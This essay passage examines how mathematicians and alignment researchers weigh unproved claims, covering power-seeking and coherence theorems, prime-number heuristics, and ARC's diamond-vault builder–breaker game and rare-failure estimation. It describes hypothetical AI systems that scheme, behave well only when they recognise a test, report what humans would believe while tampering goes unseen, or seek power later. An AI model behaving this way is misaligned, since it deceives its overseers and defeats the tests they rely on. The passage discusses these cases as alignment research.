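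Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed several of the original assumptions in a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). It covers agents that are not optimal, environments they can't fully observe and infinite sets of options. It instead requires the decision procedure to be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing some parameter can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In one small example, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It chooses B for five of the six settings, even though it isn't maximising anything. A "stubborn" procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

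This generalized the earlier result by showing that it did not depend on optimality. But the word "tend" still refers to a count of parameter settings. If someone rolls a fair die to set the number, B is very likely. If a developer sets it to 1 on purpose, the procedure chooses A, and the other five settings make no difference.

### What Turner said about citing the result

In an early online discussion of the first paper, a critic wrote that nobody should cite it as a formal proof of a core alignment argument. Turner agreed with the advice but thought the revised paper was careful enough not to need the warning. He was much harsher by March 2024, when he wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because of the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces agents which maximise reward.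 In a footnote, he jokingly listed both papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments.

Turner's main target was a related argument that training will probably produce a schemer because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. He answered with a case where counting gives the wrong prediction. Researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network saw only 992 worked examples. The number of possible answer tables that agree with those examples is 19,999 multiplied by itself about 100 million times, and almost all of these tables give wrong answers for nearly all the other pairs. Based on that count, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but it learned to generalise because training doesn't choose among the tables at random.

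Evan Hubinger, whose work on learned optimisation helped start the worry about scheming, agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said his own argument counted other things, such as a network's parameter settings, many of which may produce the same function. Turner replied that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to do that count. If Turner is right, the counting argument gives little reason to expect scheming and no reason to rule it out.

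Turner still thought the 2022 theorems were informative about systems that choose actions by how well the outcomes serve some goal. Whether they apply to a given network then depends on whether it works like that, which researchers would have to find out by studying the network.

### From keeping options open to taking control

Even an agent that met every assumption might not be dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates claims that people often treat as one. Power may be useful for many goals, but an agent with those goals may not pursue it, and an agent that pursues some power may stop far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

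The theorem paper proves results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Its claim that agents would gather resources at the expense of others is a conjecture, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower anyone. Thorstad adds that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since the agent could have fewer others to interact with.

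He also criticises the counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reorderings favour going there. In the toy example, putting ten harmless end states behind "stop" raises the chance of stopping from 1/4 to 10/13, or about 77%.

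If that reasoning is sound, developers can easily make agents harmless. If it isn't, presumably because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Thorstad sympathises with this second answer, which seems right. It applies equally to the original argument, because somebody chose to describe shutdown as one state and survival as many.

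Thorstad's argument that capable agents would probably learn decent values is weaker. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave good moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is only indirect evidence of what it would do with real power. He also claims, without proof, that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. He has shown that the theorems don't establish the danger, but he needs separate evidence to show that the danger is small.

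### The dispute over coherence theorems

The power-seeking papers at least stated their assumptions. A second dispute is about whether "coherence theorems" exist at all. The argument that relies on them has three steps.

1. There are theorems showing that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
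3. So sufficiently advanced agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. An agent maximises expected utility if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that it always prefers the option with the higher value of

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

where option by option the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes o₁ to oₙ. The argument matters to alignment because people have used it to predict the behaviour of AI systems that nobody has built yet.

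In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) denies the first step. He checked the theorems that people cite and found that none has the stated conclusion. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, establishes that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Dominated strategies don't appear in it. Another, the complete class theorem, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

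Some of the axioms have a well-known defence. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the agent prefers C to A instead, a trader can run what philosophers call a money pump, swapping the agent's C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and charging a penny each time until the agent runs out of money.

Completeness is harder to defend. It requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent managing a conservation budget has no preference between saving a wood and saving a marsh. It prefers saving the wood with £1 left over to saving the wood alone, but it still has no preference between the marsh and the wood with £1. If a utility function represented these preferences, the marsh would have the same utility as the wood both with and without the £1. But the agent prefers the wood with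 the £1, so its lack of preference can't be indifference, and no utility function can represent its preferences.

Such an agent can avoid exploitation by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this rule, an agent that starts with the wood and £1 might swap them for the marsh, then swap the marsh for the wood alone, leaving it £1 worse off. With the rule, it would refuse the second swap because it has already given up the wood with £1. It avoids the loss even though its preferences remain incomplete.

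A defender of the argument might reply that an agent following this rule has in effect settled its preferences, since after the first swap it acts as if it preferred the marsh to the wood. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a single series of choices. But if the same agent were first offered the wood alone, it could choose the wood over the marsh, so the rule doesn't give it one fixed ranking.

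### The replies to Thornley

One commenter objected that by the same reasoning there are no "voting impossibility theorems". Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a certain list of reasonable conditions. Anyone can reject one of the conditions, but it would be odd to conclude that Arrow had proved nothing. In reply, *There are no coherence theorems* relies on its definition of a coherence theorem, which no theorem fits. The definition, taken from earlier writers, requires the theorem to conclude that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

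The comparison with Arrow is a better objection to Thornley's title than to his argument. All theorems have assumptions, and calling these coherence theorems is harmless if people remember what they assume. But the three-step argument leaves out the assumption of completeness. If it were included, the second step would have to say that advanced agents will also have complete preferences, which is much less obvious than the claim that they will avoid throwing money away. Another commenter disliked the accusation that everyone had made an error, but still thought it was worthwhile to argue against completeness.

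Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* aims to support all four axioms, including completeness, by showing how agents who violate them can lose. Such arguments need further assumptions about how agents plan and choose over time, and a rule like the one about rejected options would have to violate one of these assumptions. The assumptions seem to be the right thing to disagree about, because a reader who accepts von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has to decide whether an agent that remembers its past choices is irrational.

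These theorems also describe agents that no real system closely resembles. Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* observes that the standard theorems seem suited only to highly idealised agents, whose beliefs are infinitely precise and always consistent with probability theory. Researchers can test how closely real systems satisfy the axioms, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews such tests of language models. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's choices under a budget largely but not perfectly met economists' conditions for consistent choice. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models largely satisfied the expected-utility axioms. In 2026, Qiu and colleagues found that models failed to apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, but did far better after training on the predictions of a model that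 applied it.

Mazeika's result gives some support to the conclusion of the coherence argument, whether or not the argument's first step is sound. It doesn't show that pressure to avoid dominated strategies made the models coherent, since they could have learned consistent preferences from human writing. Coherence alone also wouldn't make a system dangerous. An agent that only switches a lamp on and off maximises the expected value of a utility function that rewards exactly that. Predicting that an agent will seize resources requires knowing something about its utility function, which the axioms barely constrain.

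### The authority of a proof

The critics in both disputes used ordinary mathematical habits. They asked what "most" referred to and which axioms a theorem assumed, and they compared the full theorem with the sentence that cited it. Someone without mathematical training could easily have missed that the argument left out completeness, or that "most reward functions" did not mean "most trained agents".

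The same mathematical training also produced the theorems, which other people found persuasive partly because they were theorems. One AI safety researcher told Turner that she often pointed reinforcement-learning researchers to his paper when explaining instrumental convergence, because a formal conference paper was a much better reference for that audience than the older informal essay. But neither the essay nor the paper settles what goals training will produce in an AI system. An early version of the paper included a theorem that Turner and colleagues summarised as showing that optimal agents would usually acquire resources. They later reduced this to a conjecture, but by then a prominent critic of AI-risk arguments had apparently got the impression that the paper formalised instrumental convergence.

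Turner's own case suggests that knowing a theorem's assumptions does not stop a researcher from giving it too much weight. While he was still developing the theory, another researcher told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Turner answered that one should start with a simplified model, as a physicist might treat a cow as a sphere, and then add the differences that matter. The other researcher replied that some simplified models describe a different phenomenon. An optimal policy for a world as complicated as ours would be something like a complete list of correct answers, impossibly long to compute, and studying it might reveal little about how a skilled but limited agent behaves. Although he had found no error in his proofs, Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that he had been very wrong to disagree and that failing to listen had made his work much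 less useful.

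## How mathematicians judge statements they have not proved

Turner misjudged how much his theorems had to do with real networks, which his proofs could not establish. Mathematicians do not base their beliefs on proof alone. This weakens one possible explanation for his mistake, that they trust only proof and so get no practice at weighing anything else. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, describes the usual view in roughly those terms, with a claim counting as a mere conjecture until a proof turns it into a result that others can rely on. That view is a fair account of what mathematicians publish.

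*What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) shows that mathematicians hold unproved statements with very different degrees of confidence. Gowers sees virtually no room for doubt about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. He gives the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that the primes are spread out very evenly, at least a 90% chance of being true. Most mathematicians also think that splitting a large number into its prime factors is hard, an assumption internet security depends on, but a fast method would not astonish them.

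Mathematicians have to judge whether unproved statements are likely to be true in order to decide what to try next. Someone who wants to prove that P implies Q often looks for an intermediate statement R, and has to guess which candidates are true and likely to help. Gowers once spent a long time trying to prove a statement that someone else later refuted with a counterexample, although some of his ideas turned out to be useful for other problems.

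### Polya's patterns

George Polya wrote two volumes in 1954 on how to judge unproved statements. In the first, *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, he distinguishes demonstrative reasoning, which produces proofs, from plausible reasoning, which supports conjectures. Plausible reasoning includes a physicist's evidence, a lawyer's circumstantial evidence, and the guesses that lead a mathematician to a proof. He urged students to learn guessing as well as proving.

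The second volume sets out patterns of plausible inference. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* quotes the basic one: if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. How much more depends on how likely B would have been anyway. Gowers derives this from Bayes' rule. When A implies B,

P(A, given B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B, if A is false) × P(A is false)]

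If A implies B, finding that B is true makes A more likely. A mathematician who starts at 50% for A should rise to about 95% if B would have had only a 5% chance were A false, but only to about 53% if B would have had a 90% chance anyway. Mathematicians rarely use numbers, so Gowers calls their reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian".

Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. There are so many primes that a large even number will very probably be the sum of two of them by chance, and other patterns in number theory hold up to very large numbers before they fail. Gowers finds it much more convincing that mathematicians can predict how many ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes. For instance, they expect even multiples of 3 to have about twice as many ways as other even numbers. These predictions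 could easily have been wrong, but they are remarkably accurate.

Another of Polya's patterns is analogy, in which a statement becomes more credible if a similar one is true. Analogy can also lower confidence. In 2017 László Babai found an unexpectedly fast method for the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks have the same structure. The problem resembles factoring in a technical respect, so Gowers sees the discovery as a reason to be less sure that factoring is hard.

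Calling a mathematical statement "probably" true may seem odd, because its truth is fixed. Garrabrant and colleagues' 2016 work on logical uncertainty tries to make sense of such probabilities. Gowers suggests that mathematicians are estimating whether there is a reason for the statement to be true or false. He relies on what he calls the no-miracle principle, that if an apparent miracle happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If Goldbach's conjecture failed at some huge even number n, then n − p would not be prime for any prime p less than n. That would look like a miracle, and mathematicians have found no sign of a reason for it.

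An estimate of how likely it is that an unknown reason exists depends on which similar cases one considers. The number e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number, which advanced number theory explains. Someone who regarded the number as just another odd combination of constants would have thought this almost impossible, while someone who already knew that 163 has special properties would have been less surprised.

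### Predicting the number of twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but a short calculation predicts how many are below a million. This calculation is a heuristic argument, which gives a quantitative reason to expect a statement to be true without proving it. *On the Twin Prime Conjecture* (Maynard, 2019) sets out the steps.

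The calculation starts from a theorem. Among numbers close to n, about one in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. The argument then treats primality as if it were random. If n and n + 2 were independent, the chance that both were prime would be about 1/(ln n)². Adding up these chances gives

∫ dx/(ln x)², from 2 to 1,000,000, ≈ 6,247

But n and n + 2 are not independent. If n is an odd prime, n + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Division by 3 works the other way. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For n and n + 2 to avoid it, n must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, which has probability 1/3. The estimate therefore needs a factor of (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any odd prime p the same reasoning gives the factor

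(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

which is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. Multiplying all the factors together gives

2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … ≈ 1.3203

and 1.3203 × 6,247 ≈ 8,248. The actual number of twin prime pairs below a million is 8,169, according to both Maynard and Caldwell (2021), in *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*. The prediction is about 1% too high, whereas the uncorrected estimate is almost a quarter too low. Nobody adjusted the correction to fit the count, since it comes entirely from facts about divisibility.

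The match gets much closer for larger numbers. The first three rows below use Maynard's figures, and the last uses those in *Klein's ten planar dessins of degree 11, and beyond* (2021).

| Limit | Actual pairs | Predicted pairs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 8,169 | 8,248 | 1% |
| 10^9 | 3,424,506 | 3,425,308 | 0.02% |
| 10^12 | 1,870,585,220 | 1,870,559,868 | 0.001% |
| 10^18 | 808,675,888,577,436 | 808,675,900,456,220 | 0.0000015% |

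Maynard considers this evidence about as compelling as one could hope for. Mathematicians have also proved that, for large enough limits, the true number of twin primes is at most about 3.4 times the prediction. They have not proved that the number keeps growing, so the twin primes could in theory run out.

The method can fail badly if someone leaves out a correction. Caldwell applies the uncorrected version to numbers of the form 3^n − 1, such as 2, 8, 26 and 80, and it predicts that infinitely many of them are prime. They are all even, so 2 is the only prime among them. A less obvious omission might go unnoticed.

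### A pattern that fails beyond every computation

The same random picture predicts how many primes there are up to x. Mathematicians write π(x) for the true number and li(x), the logarithmic integral, for the estimate from integrating the density 1/ln t from 0 to x. Up to 10^12 there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and li(x) is too high by only 38,262.

In 1914, J. E. Littlewood disproved the conjecture that π(x), the number of primes up to x, is always smaller than its estimate li(x). He showed that π(x) overtakes li(x) and falls behind it again infinitely often. Gauss had found li(x) too high everywhere he looked, up to 3 million. Revers (2025), in *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)*, reports that mathematicians long believed the conjecture, and that computations have now confirmed that π(x) is smaller for every x up to 10^19.

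Littlewood's proof did not show where this first happens. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that it happens before 10^(10^(10^34)). Carter Bays and Richard Hudson later located a crossing near 1.39 × 10^316 and gave reasons for thinking it is the first. Granville and Martin, in *Prime Number Races*, call those reasons compelling. Revers points out that nobody knows this for certain, and that Bays and Hudson also listed possible earlier crossings, such as one near 10^176.

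The size of the two competing effects explains why computation gave no warning. Riemann's work on the primes suggests that li(x) should be too high by about √x/ln x on average. The number of primes also fluctuates irregularly, and Littlewood proved that the fluctuation sometimes reaches at least a fixed multiple of

√x × ln ln ln x / ln x

The fluctuation can therefore exceed the average gap once ln ln ln x is large enough. But ln ln ln x grows very slowly, from about 1.3 at x = 10^19 to about 1.9 at x = 10^316.

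Riemann's formula does give some reason to doubt that π(x) < li(x) always holds. When Granville and Martin subtract the expected gap from li(x), the corrected estimate is 1,050 too low at 10^12 and 76,456 too high at 10^15. These errors suggest that li(x) exceeds π(x) by a modest amount on average, and that a large enough fluctuation could reverse the order. The random model of the primes suggests the same, because the count of numbers picked at random with density 1/ln n would sometimes be above li(x) and sometimes below it. In Gowers's terms, Goldbach's conjecture could fail only by something like a miracle, but π(x) < li(x) could fail without one. A long run of successes is therefore much better evidence for Goldbach's conjecture than it was for π(x) < li(x).

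In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proposed two conjectures about primes. The first implies that any pattern of gaps occurs infinitely often among the primes unless small divisors rule it out. The second is that, far enough along the number line, no stretch of k consecutive numbers contains more primes than the first k numbers do. Caldwell notes that Hardy and Littlewood based the second on very little evidence, mainly the primes below 200. In 1972 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the two conjectures cannot both be true. Most mathematicians now think the second is false, even though others had verified it for k up to 500 by 1974.

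### What makes the guesses reliable

Gowers supports his account with examples, not with a record of how often mathematicians' guesses turned out to be right. Such a record would be hard to compile fairly because it could include only questions that someone eventually settled. His examples suggest why the guesses are often good.

Unproved statements are easier to judge when they are exact. If the heuristic argument had shown only that twin primes are fairly common, the counts could not have favoured the corrected estimate over the uncorrected one. Because Hardy and Littlewood stated their conjectures exactly, others could prove that the conjectures conflict with each other.

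Mathematicians have also seen many similar cases. Gowers gives the example of drawing points on a circle and joining every pair with a straight line. With one to five points, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The obvious next number is 32, but a rough count shows that the number of regions can't keep doubling. The simplest formula that still fits predicts 31, which is correct. Before checking, Gowers would give a 3/4 chance that the problem has a neat formula of this kind. If it doesn't, he thinks 31 might still come up by chance about one time in six. Bayes' rule then gives

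(3/4) / (3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4) = 18/19

so finding 31 regions raises his confidence from 75% to about 95%. The 3/4 comes from the great many counting problems he has seen, some with neat formulas and some without.

Proof can correct mathematicians' intuition when computation can't. Littlewood proved that the inequality π(x) < li(x) sometimes fails, though no computer could have counted the primes far enough to find a counterexample. Over a career, mathematicians learn which kinds of guesses tend to fail. Proofs can also support a guess. Peter Sarnak, who believes the Riemann hypothesis, has pointed out that mathematicians have proved a number of its surprising consequences without assuming it, and have refuted none.

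This correction is slow and imperfect. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) discusses proofs that turned out to be flawed and needed repair. Where there is no proof, experts can disagree about the same evidence. Andrew Odlyzko, who checked many millions of cases of the Riemann hypothesis by computer, is agnostic about it. He found that the function involved approaches its long-run behaviour so slowly that even his enormous cases may not be typical. Enrico Bombieri, a leading number theorist, seems much less willing to expect a counterexample.

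### What an alignment claim has

Researchers might claim that a training method stops an AI system from deceiving its users. They can make this claim exact, for example by predicting that the system will lie in fewer than 1% of 5,000 listed situations, so that others can test it and may refute it. But users want to know about situations that are not on the list, including ones nobody has thought of. This problem is less common in number theory, where the exact statement is usually what people wanted to know.

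Reviewers have a growing number of comparable cases for claims about present models, but none yet for claims about systems that far exceed human abilities. If a safety method has worked on ten models of increasing size, a reviewer might compare it with scaling laws, which have held up well, or with the training in Baker and colleagues' experiment, which only hid the cheating. These comparisons suggest very different probabilities, and no theorem determines which comparison is right.

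Some mistakes also take much longer to correct than others. Experiments soon expose some false claims about existing systems, but Turner took years to change his mind about his theorems, and a mistaken claim about a future system may go uncorrected until people are already using that system.

The no-miracle principle is also hard to apply to AI systems. Number theorists dismiss a conspiracy among the primes because they can think of no reason for one. A scheming AI system that recognised a test would have a reason to behave well, so under Polya's pattern a good test record should increase confidence in the system's alignment only slightly.

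The example of π(x) and li(x) shows that a long-lasting pattern can break, but not that what holds for small AI models will fail to hold for much larger ones. Number theorists can say which effect eventually makes π(x) exceed li(x), and roughly how fast that effect grows. Someone who expects a safety method to fail in larger models should likewise try to say what would change as the models grow.

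### Two readings of the theorist's experience

On the favourable reading, theorists are practised at judging plausibility. Polya claimed that no other school subject offers a comparable opportunity to learn plausible reasoning, because mathematical examples are simple and clear enough for students to notice how each piece of evidence affects their confidence. Theorists are used to asking how surprising a result would be if the claim were false, and a reviewer should ask the same about a safety test that finds no failures. They also know of long runs of confirmation that were weak evidence, so they are likely to ask for a more specific prediction than "no failures so far".

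On the other reading, theorists acquired this sense from feedback that is not available in alignment. Polya called plausible reasoning a practical skill that people learn by imitation and practice, so it may depend on what they practised on. Gowers's principles summarise experience of mathematics, and he admits he finds it mysterious that they work even there. A striking regularity in a trained network may have no short explanation, although some researchers are trying to formalise heuristic arguments for neural networks. The risk is that a theorist will find an elegant alignment claim as convincing as Goldbach's conjecture, without the centuries of checking that justify confidence in the conjecture. Psychological research on feedback and expertise can help to assess how serious that risk is.

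Both readings seem partly right. Bayes' rule works the same way in any subject, so theorists should be good at seeing which numbers a judgement depends on. But the numbers, such as Gowers's 3/4, come from experience of similar cases, and a theorist new to alignment would have to get them from people who have trained and tested many models. She could test her own estimates by writing down predictions of alignment experiments before the results came in, but only for claims that an experiment can settle.

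## Looking for counterexamples and worst cases

A theorist can sometimes judge an alignment proposal without estimating any probabilities. She can refute the claim that a method always works by finding one case where it fails.

Theoretical computer scientists routinely look for worst cases, because they usually judge an algorithm by the input it handles worst. One simple way to sort a list is to take the first item, put the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then do the same with each part. For 1,000 items in random order, this takes about 11,000 comparisons on average. But if the list is already in order, each round places only one item, and the total is 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons. A theorist can work this out without running the program.

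*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) applies the same habit to AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method leads to this may depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what much larger networks will learn. Christiano therefore looks for methods that would work however those facts turn out. He rejects a method as soon as he can tell one plausible story in which it produces egregious misalignment or costs too much to compete with unsafe methods.

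Christiano also tests the stories. One proposal was to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts what a camera will record. In his story of how this fails, the best such model describes the world atom by atom and reads the recording from the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. Facts about how atoms make up larger things would not improve the predictions, so the search would leave them out. Nobody could then use the model to check whether someone had hacked the camera. Christiano later noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that computer. The proposal still failed, because the same problem arises with a model that is less detailed but still alien to people.

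Christiano hopes to find a precise method that nobody can break, which researchers would then try out in practice. In 2021 he guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding one. If he can't, he hopes to find a simple case that seems to defeat every method and so shows what makes alignment hard.

### One round between a builder and a breaker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned this procedure into a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a case where it could fail.

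"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best to them. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos would still look excellent. The predictor must in some sense have information about the tampering, or it could not have predicted the video. The problem is how to extract that information from the predictor.

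The builder's first proposal is to add a reporter, a second output that reuses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer. The builder hopes the reporter will keep answering honestly in scenes that people can't follow.

The breaker then describes two reporters that this training might produce. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that.

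| What happens | True answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault visibly stops a robber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it, but a hacked camera still shows it | No | No | Yes |

The training scenes are all like the first two rows, so both reporters get perfect scores, and nobody can say which of them training would produce. If the people who label the scenes sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the other reporter, because it copies the mistakes.

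The builder responds by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people, and then label the scenes herself. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. If the operator exploits flaw 9, an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, but the operator knows what she did. The training data now includes correctly labelled scenes like the one in the third row, and a reporter that imitates the observer gets them wrong.

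The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons like a very thorough person and checks all 100 flaws. It does as well as the direct translator on every trick the operator can invent. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands, and a powerful enough AI system might find one. The builder could then have AI assistants extend human knowledge until people understood the attack too. But training these assistants might take far more computing power than training the system that guards the vault, which could make the method uncompetitive.

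Christiano and colleagues accept a counterexample only if the breaker can argue that the system understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows better. A thief who swapped the diamond's atoms one by one over many years would be a poor counterexample, because it's unclear what the right answer would be.

ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving the problem or towards explaining clearly why it is hard. ARC is still trying to solve it, now with a more mathematical approach.

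### What a counterexample can establish

This procedure lets people judge a proposal when they have no proof and no safe experiment. For example, researchers did not need to build a superhuman guard for the vault to discover that the first reporter might learn to imitate people. Christiano and colleagues compare the procedure's role in their work to that of proof in theoretical fields and experiment in empirical ones. It is also quick, since thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice.

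Counterexamples and theorems also use idealisation differently. Turner's theorems applied to real AI systems only if those systems resembled optimal agents. The breaker in the vault example likewise makes the unrealistic assumption that the predictor reasons with a tidy Bayesian network. But if the builder claims that a method works for every possible predictor, one possible predictor for which it fails refutes the claim, even if no company will ever train one like it.

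Many people find such stories unconvincing because real networks learn nothing so simple. Christiano replies that capable networks will probably do some reasoning of this kind, among much else, and that he has seen no alignment method that works only if the network is complicated. This is a sensible reason to start with simple cases, but a method that fails for a simple predictor might still work for the networks people actually build.

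The game tests a method only against the failure stories that people have thought of. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments and some years in which people look for a plausible way the method could fail and don't find one, rather than a proof of safety. A great deal of practical work would follow, and it might still turn up problems.

### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

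ARC is currently trying to calculate how often a network would do something catastrophic, including in situations nobody has tested. This work builds on the presumption of independence, the subject of a 2022 ARC paper. As in the twin-prime estimate, an estimator treats two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them, and then revises the estimate.

Suppose a network does something disastrous only when three internal signals are strong at the same time, and each is strong for one input in 1,000. If the signals are assumed to be independent, the probability of disaster is one in a billion. If someone then finds that the second signal is a copy of the first, the estimate rises to one in a million. Random testing would need about three billion tests without a disaster to support a bound of one in a billion. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*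 points out that sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare.

Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, gives an example from number theory in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026). Give a number the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average value of all the numbers up to 2^30, which is about 1.07 billion. Suppose someone works out 1,000 of the values and they add up to +40. Sampling assumes that the other numbers are similar and gives

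40/1,000 = 0.04

The alternative is to presume that the values average zero and are independent of one another. The 1,000 known values then tell us nothing about the rest, and the estimate is

40/2^30 ≈ 0.00000004

If the presumption is right, the first method's typical error is about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, and the second's is about 1/√(2^30), or 0.00003. That makes the second estimate about a thousand times more accurate, from the same 1,000 calculations. Winer warns that the second estimate could be terrible if the presumption is wrong. ARC is betting that whenever such a presumption fails, it fails for a reason that someone could find and give to the estimator as advice. This is the no-coincidence principle, which Gowers relies on when he judges Goldbach's conjecture.

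ARC calls an estimator "mechanistic" if it works from the computation itself, without extrapolating from examples. Winer admits that ARC has no exact definition of the word, but he offers a rule against assuming that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen. The rule applies to the whole network, to each of its parts and to anything built from them. Under this rule, a low error on 100 random inputs doesn't justify concluding that the network's average error is low. Someone might want such a strict rule because an agent could delete files only when it sees signs of a real customer, and tests without those signs would miss this. Researchers may still pick examples at random to decide what to examine closely, as long as they don't assume that the rest are similar.

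The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that for any type of network and any desired precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, averaged over networks of that type with random weights. ARC has found such an estimator for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, when the inputs follow a bell curve. The method starts from the mean, variance and similar statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them.

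A trained network's weights are far from random, so this result covers only a small part of what ARC would need. Winer divides the programme into five parts.

| Part | Purpose | State in June 2026, according to Winer |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | Estimate a network's behaviour from its weights | Often much better than sampling on random examples |
| Identifying structure | Notice what training adds to the network and turn it into advice for the estimator | ARC fully understands no non-trivial example |
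| Real data | Deal with the inputs that users actually send | Very little concrete work |
| A target | Define mathematically which outcomes are good | The most neglected part |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | Notice when a good result has come about for the wrong reasons | Nobody has stated a precise conjecture |

If everything worked, developers would watch a network train, estimate its probability of causing a catastrophe, and train it further until the estimate was acceptably small.

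ARC's plan to watch a network's training comes from a worst case. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an observer with realistic computing power could learn nothing from the code except what the program does. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore proposes recording each new piece of structure as training adds it.

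Winer exempts data from the rule. Only measurement can show how often users ask about homework, and he thinks it is safe to learn this from samples. He argues that training may have shaped the network to fool people, but nothing has shaped the natural world to do so. This exception is getting harder to defend because AI systems now write many of the web pages and messages that other AI systems read. Samples would still describe those inputs correctly, but they would be a poorer guide to what people want, which matters for choosing a target. Developers could try to filter out the machine-written text, if they can still recognise it.

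### A former researcher's criticism

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. ARC supported him in writing up his criticism, and its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends the resulting posts. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that outsiders usually took only minutes to reach questions he could not answer, such as what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour.

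Matolcsi's main worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is about facts that have no further explanation inside a network. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and a search for explanations has to treat this as given. But if the search also treated as given that a model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, it would miss a model that behaves nicely only to gain power later. He did not see how ARC could tell the two cases apart.

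He also doubted that an automatic search would focus on the right things. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A search that rewarded deeper explanations could use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything related to deception.

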